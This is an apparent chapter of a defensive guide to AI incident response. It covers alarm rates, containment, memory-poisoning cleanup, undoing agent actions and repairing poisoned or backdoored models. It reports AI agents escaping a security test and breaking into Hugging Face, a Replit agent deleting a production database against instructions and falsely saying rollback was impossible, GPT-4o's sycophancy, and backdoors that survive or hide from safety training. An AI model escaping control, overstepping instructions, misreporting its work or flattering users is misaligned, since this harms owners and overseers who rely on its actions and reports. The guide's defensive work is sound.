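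Storing text is seldom a problem. If each of the security assistant's 2,000 daily alerts produces 50 kilobytes of records, a year's records take up about 37 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Privacy is a harder problem. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) points out that prompts may contain confidential information, and a complete archive of them is itself worth stealing. The owner can restrict who reads the archive and delete records after a set period, but that period has to be longer than the longest undetected attack the owner is planning for. The agent should not be able to edit the archive.

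### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an AI service receives a million requests, of which 100 are attacks. A detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. It raises 99 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about 1% of its alarms are real. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are attacks, $s$ the share of attacks that the detector catches and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

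$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

An analyst who can check 80 alarms a day would need 126 working days to check them all. Reducing the false-alarm rate would help far more than improving the catch rate, because catching every attack would add only one more detection.

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
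| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

The table assumes that the owner can lower the false-alarm rate without missing more attacks, but making a detector less sensitive usually makes it miss more. One alternative is to combine two detectors and count only the requests that both flag. If both have the original error rates and make their mistakes independently, they will both flag 98% of attacks but only 0.01% of harmless requests, and about half of the joint alarms will be real. But the same harmless request can easily fool both detectors. For example, a customer who pastes in an article about prompt injection might set off a detector that looks for suspicious wording and another that looks for unusual topics.

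Counting repeated alarms also helps. One of OWASP's example rules suspends an access key after more than 50 failed content checks from one internet address in ten minutes. An ordinary customer is very unlikely to reach 50 by accident. However, the rule does not stop an attacker who needs only one message, or one who plants text in a document that an innocent employee opens.

Decoys produce few false alarms, because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch them. The owner could store a fake administrator password where the security assistant might come across it, and raise an alarm if anyone tries to log in with it. Even one such alarm deserves an immediate response. Decoys miss every attack that doesn't touch them, so the owner still needs the other detectors.

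The 99% catch rate is optimistic, because adaptive attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues can get past most detectors. At a catch rate of 10%, the analysts would get nearly as many alarms, 10 of them for real attacks. Monitoring therefore can't depend on recognizing hostile text. The system's tool calls and its results on known cases can reveal an attack even if the attack's wording looked harmless.

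A system can respond automatically to an alarm that is probably false if the response causes little disruption. Asking a user to log in again is a minor inconvenience, so a system can do it 10,000 times to stop 99 attacks. Shutting the service down on each alarm would do far more harm than the attacks.

### The first decisions

When an alarm looks real, the person on duty has four options for what to do with the service and has to choose one before anyone knows what has happened.

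| Decision | When it makes sense | For the security assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Nobody has confirmed the attack, and the worst likely harm is within the impact tolerance | Analysts check the flagged tickets by hand |
| Degrade | The attack depends on a feature the service can do without | Turn off web lookups and memory writes |
| Switch to the fallback | Nobody can rely on the model's answers | Fixed rules rank the alerts |
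| Stop | Further actions could cause harm that nobody can reverse, and the fallback isn't safe either | Cut off all automated changes to tickets and let alerts queue |

The limits set beforehand make this choice easier. The refund assistant described earlier could pay out at most £2,000 a day whatever an attacker did, so its owner might let it run for an afternoon while engineers investigate. An agent that can delete customer records has no such limit, so the person on duty should be able to stop it without asking permission.

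The next step is to preserve the evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies of evidence, including the model's weights and the database an assistant searches, before containing the attack. It also lists resetting an assistant's memory as a way to contain an attack. Resetting the memory before copying it would destroy the best evidence of what the attacker planted.

Copying takes time, though, and an attacker may use that time. A sensible compromise is to freeze the agent first by suspending its process and blocking its access to tools and memory. This takes seconds and erases very little. The team then copies the memory, prompts, instructions and logs. If the hash of the weights still matches the approved version, a saved copy of that version will serve as evidence. A customer renting a model can't copy the weights, so it should record the version name and ask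 the provider to preserve its records.

Then the team revokes the credentials that the agent used, meaning its passwords and access keys. The team should also revoke any credentials that appeared in the agent's inputs or memory, since the attacker may have read them, and any created during the attack. The frozen agent must not receive the replacements.

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the current NIST guidance, that an attacker left connected for observation may use the time to compromise other systems. They accept that watching the attacker can produce useful evidence, but advise discussing the idea with the legal department first.

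Finally, the team looks for the last trusted state. If investigators have an input that triggers the bad behavior, they can test it on saved copies of the memory, starting with the middle one. The result shows whether the corruption happened before or after that copy was saved, so they can rule out half the copies and repeat the test on the rest. With 64 daily copies, six tests find the day the behavior began. Each test needs several runs because the model's answers vary. The method also assumes that the memory was corrupted only once and stayed corrupted. The copy from the day before the behavior began is therefore only a candidate, and somebody still has to check it before restoring it.

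### Three guides to incident response

NIST published its guidance in April 2025 as Special Publication 800-61, Revision 3. The 2012 version described how to handle an incident step by step. Nelson and colleagues dropped that detail because methods now change too often, and vary too much between organizations, to describe in a single document. They organize the work under six functions instead: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The two AI guides fill in some of the missing detail.

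| | Nelson and colleagues, for NIST | Coalition for Secure AI | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any cybersecurity incident | Language models, with or without memory, document search or tools | Generative AI, including its suppliers |
| Detection | Combine signals from many sources and tune out false alarms | Specific AI records to log | Example alarm rules, each with an automatic response |
| Containment | Stop the incident from spreading; use automatic and manual measures | Different measures for each type of system, such as disabling an agent's tools | Measures by type of attack, such as cutting off a compromised supplier |
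| Recovery | Check backups before using them and restored systems before relying on them | Restore in stages, with closer monitoring | Retire, roll back, retrain or isolate the model |

NIST and OWASP define an incident differently, which affects who gets called to respond. NIST's definition covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and violations of law or security policy. OWASP counts any event in which an AI system's behavior leads to unintended, harmful or riskier outcomes, even if nobody attacked it. The Japan AISI, a government institute for AI safety, also wants to extend incident response to AI malfunctions. The broader definition suits the first hours of a response better, because responders often can't tell an attack from a malfunction and need to limit the harm either way.

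For the most serious incidents, OWASP suggests that a team aim to begin containment within 15 minutes, remove the cause within four hours and restore the service within eight. The guide offers these times as an example and gives no evidence that real teams can meet them. Fifteen minutes is plausible if one person has the authority to freeze the system. Four hours is plausible for switching to a saved version, but not for finding every false record in a year of training data. Nelson and colleagues note that recovery from incidents now often takes weeks or months. An owner who adopts OWASP's times should apply them to the service, which can run on a fallback, and allow more time to repair the model.

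### Hugging Face in July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the company's systems. The attack targeted servers and passwords rather than the behavior of a model, so the case is mainly evidence about how defenders cope with an automated attacker.

Hugging Face's monitoring software used language models to sort security signals, and the combination of several signals revealed the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Rob T. Lee, formerly chief of research at the security training organization SANS, adds that the attacker's early probes had each looked too minor to pass on to a person. Combining weak signals should help in such cases. But the disclosure gives no false-alarm rate, so we can't tell how much work the software creates when there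 is no attack.

The attacker moved between systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company later estimated that the attacker spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. The whole campaign lasted longer. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13.

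To contain the attack, Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses that had let a malicious dataset run code on its servers. It revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. To work out what the attacker had really done, responders then gave the records to language models, which reconstructed the timeline and listed the credentials involved. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days.

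Responders first submitted attack commands and malicious code to leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

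SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that organizations shouldn't assume their response tools will work on real attack material. A simple test is to give an old attack log to the model they plan to use. A provider might exempt approved defenders from its filters, but Lee doesn't count an exemption process as a fallback, and a team that applies during an attack may wait too long. The Coalition for Secure AI also warns that attackers can target AI tools used in investigations, and a log full of an attacker's text could easily contain a prompt injection. The model should therefore run in isolation, without permission to change anything.

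Some of the evidence was misleading. Lee reports that scattered code from the security test looked just like rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. The team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean saved images instead of trying to prove that each machine was uncompromised. Rebuilding makes sense if it takes less work than investigating and the saved images are trustworthy. It is much less useful for an assistant's memory, because a clean image would lack everything the assistant had legitimately learned since the image was saved.

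When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it had found unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets but was still checking whether the attack had affected customer or partner data. Lee later passed on the company's statement that the attacker took no user data. Lee also co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), so its main recommendations, which match Lee's, shouldn't count as independent support. Nearly everything known about the response comes from the company or from people who worked with it.

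### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

A model may need to be rolled back even when nobody has attacked it. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI described what went wrong in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

The update had passed OpenAI's usual automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery and gave more weight to the favorable results. A canary set also detects only the kinds of failure its designers thought to include. Complaints and expert unease are therefore worth recording as signals, even if nobody can yet measure the problem.

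By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The new instructions were a way to degrade the service safely during the slower rollback. OpenAI could roll back because it still had a version whose behavior it knew.

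Restoring the old model could not undo any bad advice that users may have received in the previous days. OpenAI also observed that stored user memories could sometimes make the flattery worse. An owner who rolls back a model should therefore check what the faulty version wrote to memory, because the restored version will read it.

### Cleaning an agent's memory

Investigators who find one false memory can't assume it is the only one. The attacker may have planted several, and the agent may have written new notes based on them, as agents sometimes did in experiments by Yang and colleagues. Those notes can keep the attack going after investigators delete the original memory.

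The records described above make it possible to trace these copies. Let $M_0$ be all the notes that came from the attacker's document or account. The investigators then add every note written in a session that had read one of them, and repeat:

$$M_{k+1} = M_k \cup \{m : \text{the session that wrote } m \text{ had read a note in } M_k\}$$

The team stops tracing suspect notes when a round adds no new ones. Suppose a security assistant has 1,000 notes, two of which came from a hostile web page. Sessions that read those two wrote 20 more, and sessions that read the 20 wrote another 60. The team moves all 82 to a quarantine area that the assistant can't read, then restores the ones it can confirm from original documents.

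The other method is to restore the whole memory from a copy made before the attack. If the last clean copy is three weeks old and the assistant has added 400 notes since, the team loses up to 400 notes instead of 82. But a rollback also removes planted notes that the investigators haven't found, which tracing would leave in place. Rollback is safer if the records are incomplete or the attacker used several sources. The team can then restore the newer notes in batches, starting with those from trusted sources.

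Tracing can also quarantine too much. The assistant may read ten notes in each session and use only one, so a widely read false note can soon make most of the memory suspect. Tracing also misses anything that left the system. For example, an analyst may have copied a false claim from the assistant into a report, which the assistant later reads as a trusted document.

Deleting a planted note from the assistant's main memory store may leave its contents in summaries, search indexes or saved conversations. The team has to remove those copies too, and keep the attacker's document from entering again. It should then test the assistant on tasks related to the note, since the problem probably wouldn't appear in unrelated ones. If the owner has already trained a model on the affected conversations, the model's weights need repair as well.

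### Undoing an agent's actions

By the time someone stops an agent, it may have changed records, spent money and sent messages. How much of this the owner can undo depends on the type of action.

| Action | Can the owner undo it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering an alert's severity | Yes | Restore the old value from the log |
| Paying a refund | No, but the owner can compensate for it | Ask for the money back or charge the account |
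| Emailing a customer file to a stranger | No | Tell the people affected; require approval beforehand |
| Deleting a database | Only if a usable backup exists | Restore the backup and re-enter later changes |

The idea of compensating actions comes from databases. *Sagas* (1987), by Garcia-Molina and Salem, proposed splitting a long job into steps and pairing each step with an action that makes up for it. If the job fails partway, the system runs these compensating actions in reverse order. The order matters when, for example, an agent has created a user account and then given it access to a payroll file. The owner should remove the access before deleting the account, or the system may no longer know whose access to remove.

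Even a simple reversal can erase legitimate changes made after the attack. Suppose an attacked agent changed a customer's address on Monday and the customer corrected it on Wednesday. Restoring the pre-attack address on Thursday might erase that correction. The undo program should first check whether the value is still the one the agent wrote, and pass the case to a person if it isn't. Some harm remains even after a perfect reversal. If a ticket is reopened three days after an attacked assistant closed it, the analysts have still lost three days when they could have worked on it.

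An incident at Replit, a company that offers an AI agent for writing software, shows why a system's owner needs to know in advance what they can restore. In July 2025, the agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the service. No attacker was involved. Lemkin said that he had told the agent not to make any changes, and that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

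The agent had generated its statement without checking, and Lemkin could have lost the data by believing it. Responders should get the list of available backups from the backup system itself. The agent's instructions had also been the only barrier between it and the live data, and they failed even though nobody was trying to defeat them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced an automatic separation between development and production databases. With the databases separated, an agent's mistake during development should affect only a test copy.

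GoEX, a system that Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed with undo built in, runs an agent's action and then shows the user the result, which the user can accept or undo. For actions that can't be undone, it limits in advance what the agent can access. This helps when a person can judge a result more easily than a plan, but the person has to notice the harm while it can still be undone.

STRATUS, by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), uses several language-model agents to repair faults in cloud services. When a repair leaves the service in a worse state, the system undoes it and tries another. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as the best earlier agents, though this gain reflects the whole design, not just the undo feature. The guarantee that the system won't make things worse holds only if every action can be reliably undone and a check can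 detect a worse state. Those conditions are realistic for restarting a server in a test environment, but a sent email can't be undone, and an automatic check may miss a corrupted severity rating. The tests also didn't include attackers, who might tamper with the undo log or choose actions it doesn't cover.

Actions that nobody can reverse or compensate for need approval before the agent takes them. The owner needs to keep the list of these actions short so that reviewers have time to check each one. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a single reviewer has to approve them all, the reviewer has about 14 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. If only the irreversible actions need approval and they make up 2% of the total, the reviewer has 40 to check, or one every 12 minutes.

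Software can shorten the list further by delaying the moment when an action becomes permanent. An email system can hold outgoing messages for half an hour, and a database can mark records as deleted for 30 days before erasing them. These delays help only if the agent can't override them and somebody is likely to notice the problem in time. A half-hour hold on email gives little protection to a team that reads its alerts once a day.

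## Restoring a poisoned or backdoored model

If an agent's owner trained its model on poisoned data, the attacker's influence is in the weights. Deleting false notes and reversing the agent's actions doesn't change the weights, and nobody can pick out the influence and delete it like a note. The owner has to go back to earlier weights, train new ones or try to correct the existing ones. How well any of these works depends mostly on how much the owner knows about the poisoned data.

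### How few documents an attacker needs

Language models do most of their learning in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses text collected largely from the public web. Researchers used to study attackers who control a fixed percentage of that text, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on text containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

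The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Spot checks are very unlikely to find so few poisoned documents. If the average document is 1,000 tokens long, the largest models were trained on about 260 million documents, and an inspector would have to read about a million of them at random to expect to find one that was poisoned. Gibberish is also much easier to recognize than a plausible false statement.

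Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These backdoors were simple, and the models were much smaller than today's largest. A backdoor that makes an agent take a particular harmful action in a particular situation might need more documents. The pretraining experiments also stopped before the later training that teaches a model to be helpful and refuse harmful requests, so they don't show whether the backdoors would survive it.

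The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive further training is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the study's models kept their planted backdoors through training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human ratings, and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests while the backdoor still worked.

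Later results are mixed. Souly and colleagues cite a study in which gibberish backdoors planted during pretraining survived two kinds of later training, but its models had at most 7 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size. In their own experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, then trained the model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, and how quickly depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They compared only three cases and drew no conclusion about why. Further training may therefore weaken a backdoor, but an owner can't count on it to remove one.

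### The available repairs

| Repair | What the owner has to know | Computing cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | When poisoned data first entered training | Almost none | No saved version is old enough |
| Retraining on cleaned data | Which records are bad | A full training run | Missed records plant the backdoor again |
| Partial retraining | Which records are bad, and which part of the system learned from each | Anything from a small share of a full run to nearly all of it | Bad records turn up in every part |
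| Unlearning | At least some of the bad records | Usually a small share of a full run | The attack survives although ordinary tests look good |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Nothing about the attack | Usually small | The backdoor weakens but doesn't disappear |

The table lists repairs roughly from most to least certain, not by cost. When a suitable earlier version of the model exists, rollback is both the most certain repair and the cheapest, so an owner should look for such a version before considering anything else.

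### Rollback

As with the bank's nightly copies, the restored version has to predate the first false record, not just the discovery of the attack. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that each update to a model reflects all the updates before it. Deleting the false records therefore leaves their effect in every version saved since the attack began.

Investigators who know the trigger can try it on saved versions of the model to find out when the backdoor appeared, as they would with copies of an agent's memory. With weights, the backdoor can appear well after the poisoning began. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted took effect only after a model had seen enough poisoned documents. A version that ignores the trigger may already have learned from most of the poison, and a few more poisoned documents could complete the backdoor. The bank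 needs a record of which data each version had seen, and should choose a version saved before the first poisoned document was used in training.

The bank will then want to train the restored model on the data collected since that version was saved. If it doesn't first remove the false records from that data, it will poison the model again.

A company may also have no clean version to roll back to. If it downloads a model with a backdoor and fine-tunes it ten times, all ten saved versions may contain the backdoor. It has to replace the original model and repeat the fine-tuning. A company that rents its model can't roll back unless the provider still offers an earlier version.

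### Retraining on cleaned data

If the owner can identify every bad record, retraining from scratch without them removes their influence completely. Researchers who study deletion for privacy reasons treat this as the gold standard because the person requesting deletion specifies the records, whereas the owner of a poisoned model has to find them.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested whether retraining removes a backdoor when only some of the poisoned data has been removed. They took a standard set of 50,000 small photographs, added a patch of white pixels to the corner of 500 of them, and gave all 500 the same label. A classifier trained on this data gave that label to any picture with the patch. They then retrained it after removing between 10% and 100% of the altered photographs. Removing less than 80% brought no improvement, so about 100 altered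 photographs out of 50,000 were enough to keep the backdoor working.

When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels on half the cat and dog pictures, without adding a trigger, the retrained classifier improved steadily as they removed more of the mislabeled pictures. Partial cleanup therefore helps more after a labeling mistake than after a backdoor attack.

The 80% figure comes from one kind of attack on small image classifiers and isn't a general threshold. The number of bad records left behind probably matters more than the share found. In the pretraining experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few and 250 were enough. Finding 60% of 250 documents would leave 100, which might be harmless, but finding 80% of 2,000 would leave 400. In either case, the owner wouldn't know how many were left. Goel and colleagues removed a random sample of the bad records, whereas real investigators will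 probably find the obvious ones first and miss those the attacker hid best.

When investigators catch the model giving a bad answer, they can try to trace it back to the training data. *Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) proposes doing this by elimination. The method groups training records by their effect on the weights, then approximates what the model would do without one of the groups. If the bad answer persists, that group is probably clean, so the investigators set it aside, divide up the remaining records and repeat. The method requires a recorded example of the attack, which is another reason to keep full logs.

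*Delta-Influence* (2024) instead uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training record contributed to a particular answer. Bourtoule and colleagues warned in 2019 that these calculations need a lot of computation and are hard to apply to deep networks. Tracing is still worth attempting because reading the records may reveal nothing. In a clean-label attack, for example, the attacker changes the pictures very slightly and leaves their labels correct.

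Removing more than the proven bad records often makes sense. If investigators find 40 false records from a supplier that contributed 5,000, the model's owner can drop all 5,000. The model loses some good examples, but the owner no longer depends on having found every false one. This works only if the owner tracked each record's source and the attacker used few sources.

In federated learning, many devices, such as phones, each train a shared model on their own data and send only changes to the weights ("updates") to a central server. After an attack, the model's owner may be able to identify the malicious devices and restart training without them, but thousands of honest devices would have to repeat their work. FedRecover (Cao et al., 2022) avoids most of this repeated work by storing old model versions and the devices' past updates on the server. The server replays the training without the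 malicious devices and estimates what each honest device would have sent, requesting a real update only occasionally. Any malicious device the owner missed still takes part in the replay.

### Partial retraining

An owner can prepare for retraining by limiting how much of the system any one record can affect. Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to do this.

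1. The owner divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each.
2. Within each shard, the owner adds the data in slices and saves the model's weights before adding each new slice.
3. When the system is in use, every model answers, and the most common answer wins.
4. To delete a record, the owner finds its shard, restores the weights saved before its slice, and retrains only that model from there.

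With 20 shards, removing one bad record means retraining at most 5% of the system. Poisoning usually involves more than one. If $k$ bad records fall at random into $S$ shards, the expected share of shards that contain at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^k$$

| Bad records, scattered at random over 20 shards | Share of shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
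| 250 | Practically 100% |

Fifty bad records out of millions would force the owner to retrain almost everything. Bourtoule and colleagues found that dividing the data into shards saves time only while the number of deletions is below about three times the number of shards. Above that number, it still helps to divide each shard into slices and save the weights between them.

Instead of dividing the data at random, the owner can do better by grouping records that are likely to need deletion, as Bourtoule and colleagues suggest. Against poisoning, this could mean giving each outside supplier its own shard, so that one dishonest supplier affects only one model. If the owner also adds slices in date order, they could roll that model back to the last clean date and retrain from there. But a model trained on only one supplier's data may do badly on cases from the others.

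SISA reduces accuracy because each model is trained on less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled 8 deletions from a set of shopping records 4.6 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs 2.5 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder test with 1,000 kinds of object, the method was only 1.4 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the loss to about two points. That starting model also needs to be free of poison, since the models for every shard are built from it.

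Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for privacy and deliberately did not address poisoning. According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), their guarantee also assumes that nobody chooses deletions by looking at the trained models. An investigator who traces a bad answer back to its source breaks that assumption. This probably matters less for recovery than for privacy, because the deleted record is still excluded from retraining.

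### Unlearning

Unlearning methods adjust the existing weights to try to get the same result as retraining with much less computation. Some reverse the training steps on the bad records. Others train further on the good records, or shrink the weights that matter most to the bad records.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight of these methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model that they trained to judge film reviews. The conditions were generous, with each method given a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing power of the original training. None of the eight removed every kind of poison.

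As the results for the image classifier show, accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to whether a targeted attack still works, so an owner could easily misjudge a repair. An attack meant to make the classifier worse at everything left it with 81.7% accuracy. Retraining without the poison gave 89.2%, and training further on the clean pictures gave 87.7%, which looks like a good repair that took little computation. But further training usually failed against an attack that made the classifier mislabel a few chosen pictures, even though accuracy on other pictures was nearly as good as after retraining.

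The usual test of unlearning is also unreliable. It asks whether an outsider can tell from the model's answers that a record was in the training data. Most of the methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a more sensitive test, in which they added invisible random noise to some training pictures and kept a copy of the noise. After unlearning, they calculated for each picture

$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi \rangle}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g \rVert}$$

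where $\xi$ is the noise, $\varepsilon$ is its strength, and $g$ is the direction in which changing the clean picture would increase the model's error fastest. If the model keeps no trace of the noise, $I$ averages about zero. The test found traces that the usual one had missed.

An owner could test an unlearning method before any attack by adding noise to a few hundred harmless pictures and later checking whether the method removes the traces of that noise. The noise has to be added before training, so the test can't help an owner who thinks of it after an attack. Passing would also be only partial evidence that the method works, since some methods removed the traces of the noise but not the effects of a targeted attack.

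Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures and checked both on simpler models. Poisoned records moved the weights much further than the same number of ordinary records, so a short repair may not move them all the way back. The poison also moved the weights in a direction almost unrelated to the direction clean data moves them. If that holds for larger models, even long training on clean data could fail to undo the attack.

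Owners who have found only some of the poisoned data have fewer options, but selective synaptic dampening did surprisingly well. This method shrinks the weights that matter far more to the known bad records than to the rest of the data. In the white-patch experiment, it removed the backdoor when Goel and colleagues gave it only 10% of the altered photographs, whereas retraining needed more than 80%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 9 percentage points, and it did not repair the model trained on swapped cat and dog labels.

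Goel and colleagues found a likely reason. A few weights were extremely important to the white patch, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many. The method may therefore work only on backdoors that depend on a few weights. Some backdoors apparently don't, since those in Khilar's poisoned language models survived the resetting of every suspicious weight. Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested dampening on their image classifier, where it failed to remove subtler poison completely even with the full list.

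In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved the method, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods when the owner has identified all the poisoned data and found that success still varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. In April 2026, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* still described existing methods as degrading rapidly when the owner has identified less than 80% of the bad data. This description came from a review of earlier work, including that of Pawelczyk and colleagues, so it isn't an independent result.

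An attacker can also target the repair. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poisoned data designed to slow down unlearning. The attack works on methods whose running time depends on the data. An owner who relies on such a method to meet a recovery time target should set a time limit after which the team switches to full retraining.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

Fine-tuning is the easiest repair to start because the owner doesn't have to know anything about the attack. This makes it attractive for a downloaded model that might contain a backdoor. But of all the repairs, fine-tuning gives the owner the least reason for confidence that the backdoor is gone. The German-language backdoor weakened only slowly under clean training, and the backdoors in the sleeper agent models survived training on good examples.

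Fine-tuning may still be worthwhile as a stopgap while a better repair is under way. If the owner knows the trigger and finds that it now works 5% of the time instead of 100%, an attack has become harder. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure any improvement. The owner also has to repeat the model's safety tests, because Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals.

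### Removing a backdoor without finding it

All these repairs are hardest when nobody has found the backdoor, and some backdoors are provably undetectable (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022). *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a backdoor can sometimes be removed without first detecting it. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

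The idea comes from a 1980s method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose an addition program gives a wrong answer for a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, we pick a random number $u$, have the program calculate $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then have it add the two results. The $u$ cancels out, so the answer should be $x + y$. Each of the three calculations is wrong about 15% of the time, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. If we repeat this with many values of $u$, the most common answer is almost certainly right. This works even if $x + y$ is one of the sums the program gets wrong, because we never have it calculate that sum directly.

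Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to a model that predicts a number, such as the price of a house. Suppose the true price is close to a linear function of the house's features, meaning that each feature adds a fixed amount per unit. An attacker submits a house $x^*$ that triggers a backdoor. The defender chooses two random houses that lie on a straight line with $x^*$, at distances $t_1$ and $t_2$ from it in the same direction. The model gives prices $f_1$ and $f_2$ for them, and the defender extends the line back to $x^*$:

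$$\hat{y} = \frac{t_2 f_1 - t_1 f_2}{t_2 - t_1}$$

The defender repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median. The attacker controls $x^*$ but not the random houses, and a model that is accurate on average will be right about most of them. Averaging the model's answers for houses very similar to $x^*$, as some other defenses do, wouldn't be safe, because an attacker can corrupt all of those answers too.

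This method doesn't need clean data or access to the weights, but errors grow as the defender extends the line. In the basic version, with $n$ features and a final error of at most $\delta$, the model normally has to be accurate to within $\delta/20n$. To price a house with 100 features to within £1,000, the model would have to be accurate to within 50p on nearly all ordinary houses.

The proofs also need strong assumptions about the problem. The true answers must be close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a member of a family that includes shallow decision trees, and the defender must know how inputs are distributed. The main results assume a uniform distribution, which real data on houses and loan applications doesn't follow. The owner can check the model's average accuracy with a random sample, but usually can't check the assumptions about the problem, and the guarantee doesn't hold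 if they are wrong.

Where they hold, an owner with enough clean data could often train a simple model and discard the suspect one, so the method is useful mainly when clean data is scarce or training is expensive. Nobody has extended it to language models, whose answers don't follow any such formula. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work on real systems.

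### Returning the model to service

How much testing a repaired model needs depends on how the owner repaired it.

| Repair | Evidence the owner should have before the model returns |
|---|---|
| Rollback | The hash matches the saved version, and the data records show that this version predates the first bad record |
| Full or partial retraining | An account of how investigators searched for bad records, which sources they dropped, and what they could not check |
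| Unlearning or fine-tuning | Repeated tests with the known trigger and variations on it, tight limits on what the model can do, and a date for replacing it |

Rolling a model back to a version from before the attack needs the least testing, because the owner can check records of the data that version learned from. After unlearning, the owner can judge the model only by its behavior, so the evidence is only as reliable as tests of an opaque model.

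However the owner repairs the model, they should confirm that the attacker can't use the same route again. If the false records came through a customer complaint form, the next retraining will pick up new ones unless someone checks the complaints before then.

Tests with the trigger should use examples that were not used in the repair, since the model may have learned to handle only those. Testers should also give the same inputs to a model known to be clean. If a clean fraud model wrongly approves 3% of the attacker's payments and the repaired one approves 4%, the difference may be chance, but if the repaired one approves 30%, the backdoor is probably still there. Investigators who never found the trigger can't run this comparison, so they should prefer rollback or full retraining.

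The owner can then bring the model back gradually. A bank might use its fixed rules to decide on payments for two weeks while it records what the restored model would have done, and then let the model handle small payments first. This shows whether the model does its ordinary work well. It is much less useful for showing whether a backdoor remains, because the attacker can wait to use it until the model is handling large payments again.

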